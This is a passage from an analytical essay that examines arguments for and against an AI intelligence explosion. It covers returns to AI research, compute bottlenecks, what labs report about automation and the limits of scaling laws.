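The hyperbolic model rests on Moore's law. Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort. A system with twice the capacity then gains twice as much capacity from the same effort, so its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, has halved. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, and that doubling the transistors on a chip does not double a computer's intelligence.

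The objection about effort is weaker than he suggests. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort per *unit* gained, whereas the 18-fold figure is for the effort per *doubling*. With the earlier values for chips (λ = 1 and β of about 0.2), the research needed for one more transistor fell almost as fast as the transistor count rose. The rate of change in Bostrom's model would then be proportional to I^1.8 instead of I², and growth would still be hyperbolic.

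The distinction between transistors and intelligence matters much more. If intelligence rose by one unit with each doubling of the transistor count, every unit would take more effort than the last. If optimization power were also proportional to intelligence, growth would be slower than exponential. Bostrom's argument depends on a measure of intelligence that avoids this result, but he does not supply one.

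### Acceleration despite diminishing returns

Falling research productivity does not by itself prevent hyperbolic growth. The growth law from the previous section makes the speed of progress proportional to R^λ · A^(1−β), where R is research effort. Suppose that AI does all the research, and let A be the efficiency of its software. A fixed stock of chips, C, can run more AI researchers as the software becomes more efficient, so R = C · A. Ord substitutes this into the growth law and gets:

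dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, or equivalently, whenever r, the returns to research, is greater than 1. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes further percentage gains about 1.4 times harder, but it also doubles the number of researchers. The growth rate therefore rises by about 40% with every doubling. If the first doubling took a year, efficiency in the model would reach infinity after about 3.4 years. If β were 1.5 instead, each doubling would take about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

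This is an important reply to Thorstad's point that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles. The number of AI researchers compounds over the same cycles, so the outcome depends on which grows faster. Thorstad treats the decline as one of five reasons that place a burden on advocates, not as decisive, and he notes that some advocates' models already include it. Under the equation, advocates could meet the burden with evidence that λ exceeds β, but the equation itself is not evidence that it does.

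The quantity in the equation also differs from the one in Thorstad's definition. A rise in A produces more researchers, but not cleverer ones. Ord calls the result a labour explosion, though he considers it a rough lower bound because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

Additional copies of an AI may also contribute less than additional human researchers. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, assume by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute. A commenter on the paper objected that each human researcher brings new ideas, training and background, while copies of an AI are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining that a company could duplicate Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that kept hiring ordinary engineers would have to accept increasingly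 weak candidates. The commenter agreed that the first few copies would each add roughly a full researcher, but expected later copies to add less, because a large company of Avas would share her blind spots and suffer from groupthink. If so, λ is smaller and hyperbolic growth is harder to reach.

Economists have studied similar feedback in the whole economy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that Erdil and Besiroglu examined 12 arguments for and against AI accelerating economic growth roughly tenfold. They gave this even odds by the end of the century, with great uncertainty. Such growth would transform society, but it would not require AI many times more intelligent than people. Thorstad treats economic versions of the hypothesis as a separate subject.

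### Weak and strong versions

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson define the singularity hypothesis more broadly than Thorstad does, as predicting a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. They distinguish a weak version from a strong one. In their view, the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments in its favour and faces less serious objections. They also defend the strong version as a possibility that deserves serious attention. Kirk-Giannini nevertheless accepts, in the abstract of his talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. He considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities enough to matter for safety.

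Thorstad does not accept the weak version as a defence. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an October 2025 interview with Into AI Safety, he describes it as the claim that AI will improve until it reaches AGI, without necessarily accelerating or going orders of magnitude beyond humans. He calls this an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion. He also says that everyone agreed on the stronger definition until very recently, and that people who propose the weak one cite nobody for it.

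The historical record supports Thorstad only in part. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid increase to intelligence far above the human level, with each generation of systems creating a more intelligent one. That definition does not mention accelerating growth, and Thorstad notes that Chalmers models the explosion as exponential, or growth at a constant percentage rate. But the claim has required AI to end up far beyond humans from the start, so anyone who drops that requirement is defending a new claim.

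Rapid self-improvement may still occur, and Ord gives several reasons to fear it even if the gains soon run out. Capabilities might advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would leave fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. A company a few months ahead of its rivals could also gain a much larger advantage.

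Thorstad answers that a slower and less extreme process makes catastrophe harder to argue for, because competitors would have time to catch up and people would have time to react. Advocates would also need to explain how AI with more ordinary abilities, such as hacking or social influence, could permanently disempower humanity. "Nearly as worrying" is therefore too strong for a weak version that includes only steady progress to AGI, though it is more plausible for one in which years of progress happen in months.

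That intermediate version survives Thorstad's objections best. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reviews the strongest theoretical results against runaway self-improvement and concludes that none of them limits what AI could achieve through bounded self-improvement under human direction.

A burst of progress does not require accelerating growth. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, that a technology is improving at 40% a year, and that AI suddenly raises research effort tenfold and then holds it there. The growth rate jumps to 400% a year and falls from then on. The technology still improves tenfold in about two and a quarter years, compared with more than 22 years if effort had stayed at its old level. Anyone who predicts such a burst has to show that AI can supply the extra effort and that no bottleneck would cancel it out, but this claim is much easier to defend than sustained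 hyperbolic growth.

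## Whether automated research can outpace diminishing returns

Human research effort cannot outgrow the rest of the economy forever, but AI research might escape this limit if better software keeps increasing the number of automated researchers. If this feedback loop is strong enough, it produces a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers.

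### The threshold r = 1

Ord's model assumes that AI does all the research and that research effort is proportional to the efficiency of the AI's software, A. Progress then accelerates if the returns to research, r, are above 1. At r = 1, each doubling of A takes twice as much work as the last, but there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it. The number of researchers grows faster than the work when r is higher, and more slowly when r is lower.

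The growth law gives the exact times. If β is 1, then λ equals r, and for some constant k:

growth rate of A = k · A^r / A = k · A^(r−1)

Every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1). At r = 0.8 this factor is 0.87, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. At r = 1.2 it is 1.15, so each doubling takes about 13% less time. If the first one takes 12 months, the times at r = 1.2 form a series with a finite sum:

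12 + 10.4 + 9.1 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.871) ≈ 93 months

| Improvement in A | Years at r = 0.8 | Years at r = 1 | Years at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (1 doubling) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 1,024-fold (10 doublings) | 20 | 10 | 5.8 |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 101 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Infinite | never | never | 7.7 |

If there is a minimum generation time, as Ord expects, no real system could follow the last column to its end, where the twentieth doubling takes only about 26 days.

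The first few doublings differ much less between values of r. At r = 0.8 there is no explosion, but software still becomes 32 times as efficient in under seven years with no additional chips. A value of r slightly below 1 would therefore refute the prediction of an explosion without showing that progress will soon be slow.

### Estimates of r for software

AI has not yet taken over all of AI research, so estimates of r come from the history of human research on software. Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess and found an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, converts that error into a 95% interval and compares it with two later estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill and one from Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden.

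| Field | Who estimated it | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Daniel Eth and Davidson use figures of this kind in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to estimate whether r would exceed 1 if AI systems could handle the entire development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the finished system. They compare how quickly software doubled in performance with how quickly research inputs grew. Their estimates of r range from 1 to 4, so they think an explosion might well happen. Davidson writes in a follow-up, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, that AI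 could then go from human level to superintelligence in a few months or years, though he describes the follow-up as a quick best guess.

Only the estimate for language models has an interval for r entirely above 1, and chess programs may be a poor guide to chatbots. All the estimates also share the method's weaknesses, such as uncounted inputs, which can make r look too high. The evidence is compatible with an explosion but does not strongly favour one.

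### Whether more copies mean more research

The value of r depends partly on λ, the gain from adding researchers at the same time. Past data come from laboratories that hired more people. In an explosion, the new researchers would be copies of an AI, and later copies might add less than the first few, as discussed in the previous section's example of an imaginary company of Avas.

In his October 2026 essay *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam notes that in Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume a larger effect. In their 2026 paper, doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4.

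Naam argues that experiments with teams of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) suggest far smaller gains. Adding agents helps a team finish many problems sooner, but does much less to help it solve harder ones. He distinguishes several degrees of diminishing returns. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.1, doubling output takes 1,024 times as many agents. Logarithmic returns diminish even faster, because each doubling of the number of agents adds only the same fixed amount of output. He thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams suggests logarithmic returns or worse.

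If the rate of progress depended on the logarithm of the number of agents, an explosion would be ruled out for almost any β. Going from one million agents to two million would raise the rate by only 5%, so growth would speed up only if doubling A made further percentage gains less than 5% harder. That requires a β below about 0.07, and β was about 0.2 even for chips, the encouraging case.

However, Naam's evidence measures how well teams do on one hard problem, not how fast a technology improves. Much of AI research consists of separate jobs, such as tuning many parts of a training program, and Naam accepts that returns on independent jobs can be linear. His evidence limits λ severely only if progress depends mainly on a few problems that do not divide well. He expects that it does, because he thinks a self-sustaining loop would need repeated conceptual breakthroughs, but he wishes there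 were more data. His comparison also extends the measured curves to a billion agents, far more than in any team tested.

Teamwork among agents is also new. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours in the work behind its announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and gives them tools to exchange messages. The article suggests that such swarms may be a new way of turning compute into performance, "at least up to a point", but warns that they may be prone to groupthink. Results from models not trained to work together could therefore understate what later teams of agents can do.

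Tadepalli objects to counting copies for a different reason. If enough weak researchers could replace any strong one, then some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The objection is a reason not to expect much from a huge number of mediocre agents. But it also implies that a single agent better than any human could contribute something no number of human researchers could match, which a simple count would miss.

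### Research that needs experiments

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. In a software explosion, each AI researcher would have less and less compute for experiments.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how much this matters in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using changes in the relative prices of research labour and compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. If σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When labour L and experimental compute E have equal weight,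 research effort is:

R = (½·L^s + ½·E^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

They estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted all research compute, but at −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest current models. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the formula, a thousandfold increase in labour with no extra compute raises research effort about 330-fold if σ is 2.58 and not at all if σ is 0.

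Whether automated research can outpace diminishing returns depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a trial on a small model reliably shows what will work on a large one, plentiful AI labour can design many small trials and choose among them carefully. If only trials near full size are informative, the supply of chips limits the pace of research. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and note that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with training runs.

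Better algorithms may also need more training compute before they help. Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes independent of scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the level of algorithmic progress and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect unless T also increases.

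The true relation is surely less rigid. But estimates of r mostly come from years when training compute was growing several-fold annually, and if much of the software progress depended on that growth, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Of the objections to a software explosion, this one and the shortage of experiments seem the hardest to answer with current data.

### Two conditions instead of one

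Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, keeps the growth law but separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output that AI gets from each unit of inference compute on those tasks, which includes doing the same task better. He shows that an explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and that extra speed in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

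If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. Suppose AI does a share α of the tasks with unlimited compute. The most research that L human researchers can then make possible is:

L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The parameter σ measures how easily research tasks can substitute for one another. If σ is 0 and AI does 90% of the tasks, research can be at most ten times what people would achieve alone, as in Thorstad's bottleneck argument. With Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. For a given σ, the limit rises only if α, the share of tasks AI does, grows.

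If AI becomes more capable but the amount of compute stays fixed, compute becomes the bottleneck. AI can do more kinds of work, but each task gets less compute. Total research effort can never exceed the number of human researchers plus the number of researchers the AI is equivalent to.

Tadepalli therefore calculates two returns, and each has to be above 1. For efficiency, he estimates that the output from a unit of compute on a fixed task has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the continuously compounded rates gives:

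efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

He bases his estimate of capability returns on the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled human takes. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that AI could not yet do. Together, these figures imply that each doubling of cumulative research cuts the share of work that only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5. This raises the human limit about 11-fold, or by 3.45 doublings, so the capability returns are 3.45.

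The uncertainty is large. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both at once | – | – | 49% |

He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The comparison between the two conditions is more reliable. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of draws, and uncertainty about its growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

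His value of 1.07 combines very different estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. That source alone would give efficiency returns of about 1.36. One-sixth of the weight goes to the small, scale-independent gain found by Gundlach and colleagues, which alone would give about 0.1. If research effort includes compute for experiments, it has grown at a rate of about 1.15 instead of 0.86, and his value falls to 0.8.

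The capability figure depends on even less data. Only 15 of the tasks behind the 60% estimate take people more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours, whereas real research projects last for weeks or months. Starting Tadepalli's method from one-hour tasks instead of four-hour tasks lowers the capability returns to about 1.4. That is still above 1, which supports his conclusion that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, provided that progress on METR's tasks carries over to real research.

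Some omissions make an explosion easier in the model than in reality. The model's compute is used only to run AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments or training cannot slow them down. Other omissions make an explosion harder. In the model, AI never automates research completely, and superhuman judgement about which ideas to pursue counts only as greater efficiency on that one task. Tadepalli presents the model as a theory of how AI labour could contribute to an explosion, not a full account of compute's role.

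### How strong the feedback is now

The simple threshold assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. That would be reasonable if AI did all the research, but people still do much of it. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiplied r by the effect of better algorithms on capability and by the effect of capability on research effort. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

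They take r to be about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points, so the loop reaches the threshold if each point increases research effort by about 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold it would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

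To estimate the actual effect, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in their productivity. That gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded, or roughly 0.6 of the strength the loop needs. At that strength, a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by a little under 50%.

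Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough to sustain acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineering is only part of research. However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase, and they see ample evidence that each new point now helps more than earlier ones did. Crossing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration. AI may quickly improve the parts of model training that are easy to check, after which the remaining parts would limit progress. If the code that runs calculations on chips already achieves 50% of the possible speed, for instance, even perfect code could only double that speed.

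A METR survey of technical workers found smaller self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. If these gains applied to research over the same 16 points, the loop would have only about 0.15 to 0.3 of the required strength. This is close to Naam's (2026) view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

Naam relies heavily on internal OpenAI data. The company's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Naam estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes, compared with three hours for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on METR's coding tasks.

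Tadepalli's calculation uses the growth of the time horizon, not its level, so this gap alone does not refute it. The horizon's lack of growth is more troubling. On OpenAI's own tasks, the horizon was about the same in July as over the first seven months of the year, although METR's measure had been doubling every few months. Researchers may have started giving the models harder or vaguer tasks, which would hide an improvement. But if the horizon on real research is in fact flat, the capability condition fails.

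### What the laboratories report

The laboratories' figures on automation are self-reported, and most measure activity. OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of inference a day, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. It also says the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. None of these figures measures how much faster the models improved as a result.

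Anthropic has also compared AI with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic reports that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks, but Naam points out that Claude completed none of the tasks in the same data entirely on its own.

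In September 2026 Anthropic reported that, by its own measurements, it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay written in a personal capacity by an OpenAI employee, METR found in a later study that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. A few days earlier Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration attributable to AI.

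METR's staff had extensive access to the company, so the study is better evidence than a laboratory's statement about itself. Sceptics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* object that Anthropic removed much of the data from the public version, and that its spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. The restriction to well-specified tasks also matters, because Cunningham and colleagues consider acceleration in narrow, easily checked skills more likely in the near term than acceleration in the broader abilities that most economic work requires.

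A doubled pace would not show that the feedback loop had crossed the threshold, even if AI caused the whole increase. Let x be the loop's strength, with 1 as the threshold. Each unit of progress from additional chips and staff leads to x more units through better AI researchers, then x², and so on. Below the threshold, steady growth is therefore 1/(1 − x) times as fast as it would be without feedback. Progress is 1.25 times as fast at x = 0.2 and 2.5 times as fast at x = 0.6, the upper estimate from Cunningham and colleagues. In both cases the loop only multiplies growth that comes from outside it, so progress would slow again if the supply of chips and staff stopped growing.

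## What scaling laws say about returns to more compute

Much of the growth that this feedback loop multiplies comes from additional chips, so it matters how much models improve with more compute. Scaling laws provide the most precise estimates available. Optimists cite them because the improvement has been so regular, but the same formulas imply steeply diminishing returns.

### How researchers fit the laws

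Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's final loss, and look for a formula that reproduces the results. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When they plotted loss against each input with both axes logarithmic, the points lay close to straight lines. A straight line on such a plot means that loss is proportional to the input raised to a fixed power, which is the slope of the line. They found one such power law for each input, valid when the other inputs are plentiful:

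L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

- L is the loss on text the model has not seen.
- N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words.
- D is the number of training tokens.
- C is training compute, divided as well as possible between a larger model and more text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND.
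- N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants from the fit. They depend on how the researchers split text into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling a language model's parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, doubling the data by 6% and doubling the compute by 3.4%. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. They saw no sign of a bend at the upper end, though they noted that the curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero.

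Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that flattening into the formula. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can know exactly how a text will continue.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
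- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. B and β play the same roles for data.

The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (A and β here are unrelated to the A and β in the growth law for research.)

The formula showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives:

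L = 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99

Almost all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94 for Chinchilla. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending extra compute mainly on model size. Given ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing both about equally, each by a little over three times. They attribute part of the difference to the earlier study's failure to adjust its training schedule for shorter runs, which made training on less text look worse than it needed to.

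*Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) notes that researchers dispute the scaling law's fitted values but still widely use its form. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula, when fitted to small models, predicts the losses of large models poorly, and that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens. Extrapolating the formula by many orders of magnitude is therefore risky, whether the conclusion is optimistic or pessimistic.

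### A million times the compute

With an exponent of 0.05, the loss halves when compute rises by a factor of:

2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,050,000

The formula from Kaplan and colleagues gives a loss of 5.95 for a tiny training run of about 9 trillion FLOP and 2.98 for a run a million times larger.

Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. By this measure, the compute required rises with the 20th power of the accuracy, the data with the 11th, and the number of parameters with the 13th. Computer scientists often count a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as some power of the goal, but in practice those powers are rarely higher than 3. The published graphs make the trend look better than it is, because both axes are logarithmic and the loss axis covers a much smaller range. Ord told 80,000 Hours that with compute needs rising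 this steeply, "probably it's game over" after two more halvings of the loss.

According to Ord, better algorithms don't change this relation. They cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but the next improvement still requires multiplying compute by the same factor as before.

The Chinchilla formula is even less favourable because of the floor E. If a developer always chooses the best combination of model size and amount of training text, the part of the loss above E falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), or about −0.15. The table starts both formulas at a loss of 1.93, roughly the lowest the Chinchilla formula gives for Chinchilla's compute budget. The shared starting point is only for comparing the shapes of the formulas, since the two teams used different text.

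| Increase in compute | Loss with exponent 0.05 and no floor | Loss under the Chinchilla formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 10-fold | 1.72 | 1.86 |
| 100-fold | 1.53 | 1.81 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.37 | 1.77 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 0.97 | 1.72 |

Under the second formula, no amount of compute could halve the loss again, because half of 1.93 is well below 1.69.

How poor the returns look depends partly on the measure. Loss is a logarithm, so when it falls from 5.95 to 2.98, perplexity (the equivalent number of equally likely tokens) falls from about 380 to 20. Another option is to measure only the avoidable loss, which under the Chinchilla formula halves with every 90-fold increase in compute. That is far less than a million-fold increase, but each further halving still takes 90 times as much compute as the last.

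Ord calls progress impressive as a function of time but poor as a function of resources, and he does not conclude that scaling has failed. He cites fourfold yearly growth in training compute, a rate at which a million-fold increase takes ten years. If better algorithms also triple the value of that compute each year, an equivalent gain takes under six. He also thinks the economic value of AI may rise much faster than its measured quality, in which case a developer could keep paying for larger models for some time. A few more steps of expensive scaling might also be enough to produce AI that can improve itself.

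### Whether intelligence keeps up with hardware

Thorstad uses a broader version of this point against the singularity hypothesis, arguing that intelligence grows sublinearly with computing power, so doubling hardware less than doubles intelligence. If intelligence instead rose in proportion to computing power, exponential growth in hardware would bring exponential growth in intelligence.

His main evidence is *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which draws on decades of records from five fields. In each field, every tenfold increase in computing power came with roughly the same gain.

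| Field | Measure | Gain from ten times the computing power | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 104 |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F smaller | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 33 |

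Chess shows how returns to compute can diminish. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million, so each additional move of foresight takes ten times the work. Similarly, doubling a weather model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation.

Some of these results are weak. The oil figure comes from one company, because Thompson and colleagues dropped three others whose data were too sparse or unreliable. They also corrected for drilling getting harder each year. The protein figure is based on five systems, including both versions of AlphaFold, which differed in method as well as in computing power.

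The choice of measures is a more serious problem for Thorstad. Forecast error cannot fall below zero, and success rates and protein scores cannot exceed 100, so all three must eventually flatten however capable the system becomes. The Elo scale has no ceiling but, as Ord pointed out, it is logarithmic. Ten times the computing power produced a gain of 242 points, which is about a fourfold rise in underlying strength. This supports sublinear returns, but the claim that exponential inputs produce "at best" linear gains depends on the scale.

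Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes these metrics to supply others that show consistent exponential growth, and says that nobody has. He wrote this before METR published its time horizon metric, which has since doubled every few months. That metric is at least a candidate, although it measures the length of tasks rather than intelligence, and its growth reflects better methods as well as more hardware.

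He also argues from the number of transistors in the best chips, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would now be about 33 million times more intelligent than they were in 1972. Anyone who accepts this figure has to explain what it means and why such an increase would bring a matching increase in the ability to design AI. This argument strengthens the objection to Bostrom's use of Moore's law, but it doesn't apply to people who measure progress by what the systems can do.

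In a footnote, Thorstad applies the same reasoning to the scaling laws. He points out that a power law between inputs and loss falls far short of hyperbolic growth and, on the leading estimates, even of the proportionality that Chalmers needs. With an exponent of 0.05, 10% more compute lowers the loss by only 0.5%. The comparison with Chalmers is indirect, because his thesis is not about compute. Thorstad also notes that any one input can become a bottleneck, which follows directly from the formulas. Under the Chinchilla law, even an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would lower the loss only from 1.94 to 1.85, so the supply of text is important.

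None of this shows that AI will stay below any particular level. Chess programs improved linearly, by about 38 Elo points a year on average, and that was enough to surpass every human. By 2021 the best program was rated 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's highest rating.

### Small errors and long tasks

The most common reply to the scaling laws is that loss is not ability, since small gains in accuracy matter so much on long tasks. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that the system gets each one right with probability *p* independently of the others, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The probability of completing H steps is p^H. Setting this to one half gives the length the system completes half the time:

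H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

An improvement in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks of 693 steps half the time, up from 69. This assumes that errors are independent and that any error fails the task.

However, the formula alone does not show that more compute brings large returns. When *p* is close to 1, H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so doubling the length requires halving the error rate. If the error rate fell only as fast as loss does in Kaplan and colleagues' law, that would again take a million times the compute. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% would take 10^20 times as much. The reply therefore works only if errors on useful steps fall much faster than the average loss.

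A model's abilities could quite plausibly improve faster than its loss falls. Much of the loss that remains in a good model comes from things no reader could predict, such as the name a novelist gives a character, and a model can do a sum correctly without predicting them. METR's results also suggest this. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows about sevenfold a year, whereas if task length scaled with compute at an exponent of 0.05, a fourfold increase in compute would lengthen tasks by only 7%. Better training methods and longer reasoning account for some of the difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

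Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the idea on a deliberately simple task. Each model had a dictionary assigning a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one or more of these words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

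In the first experiment, Sinha and colleagues tested two families of open models, ranging from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Every model except the two smallest was almost perfect on the first step, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. The improvement with size did not seem to diminish. Sinha and colleagues chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes in each family, and an eightfold range of sizes is too small to show what would happen over several orders of magnitude.

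Another experiment gave leading models many words at once and measured the most words each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The models could reason before answering. The last column of the table shows the per-step accuracy that would produce each result if the steps were independent.

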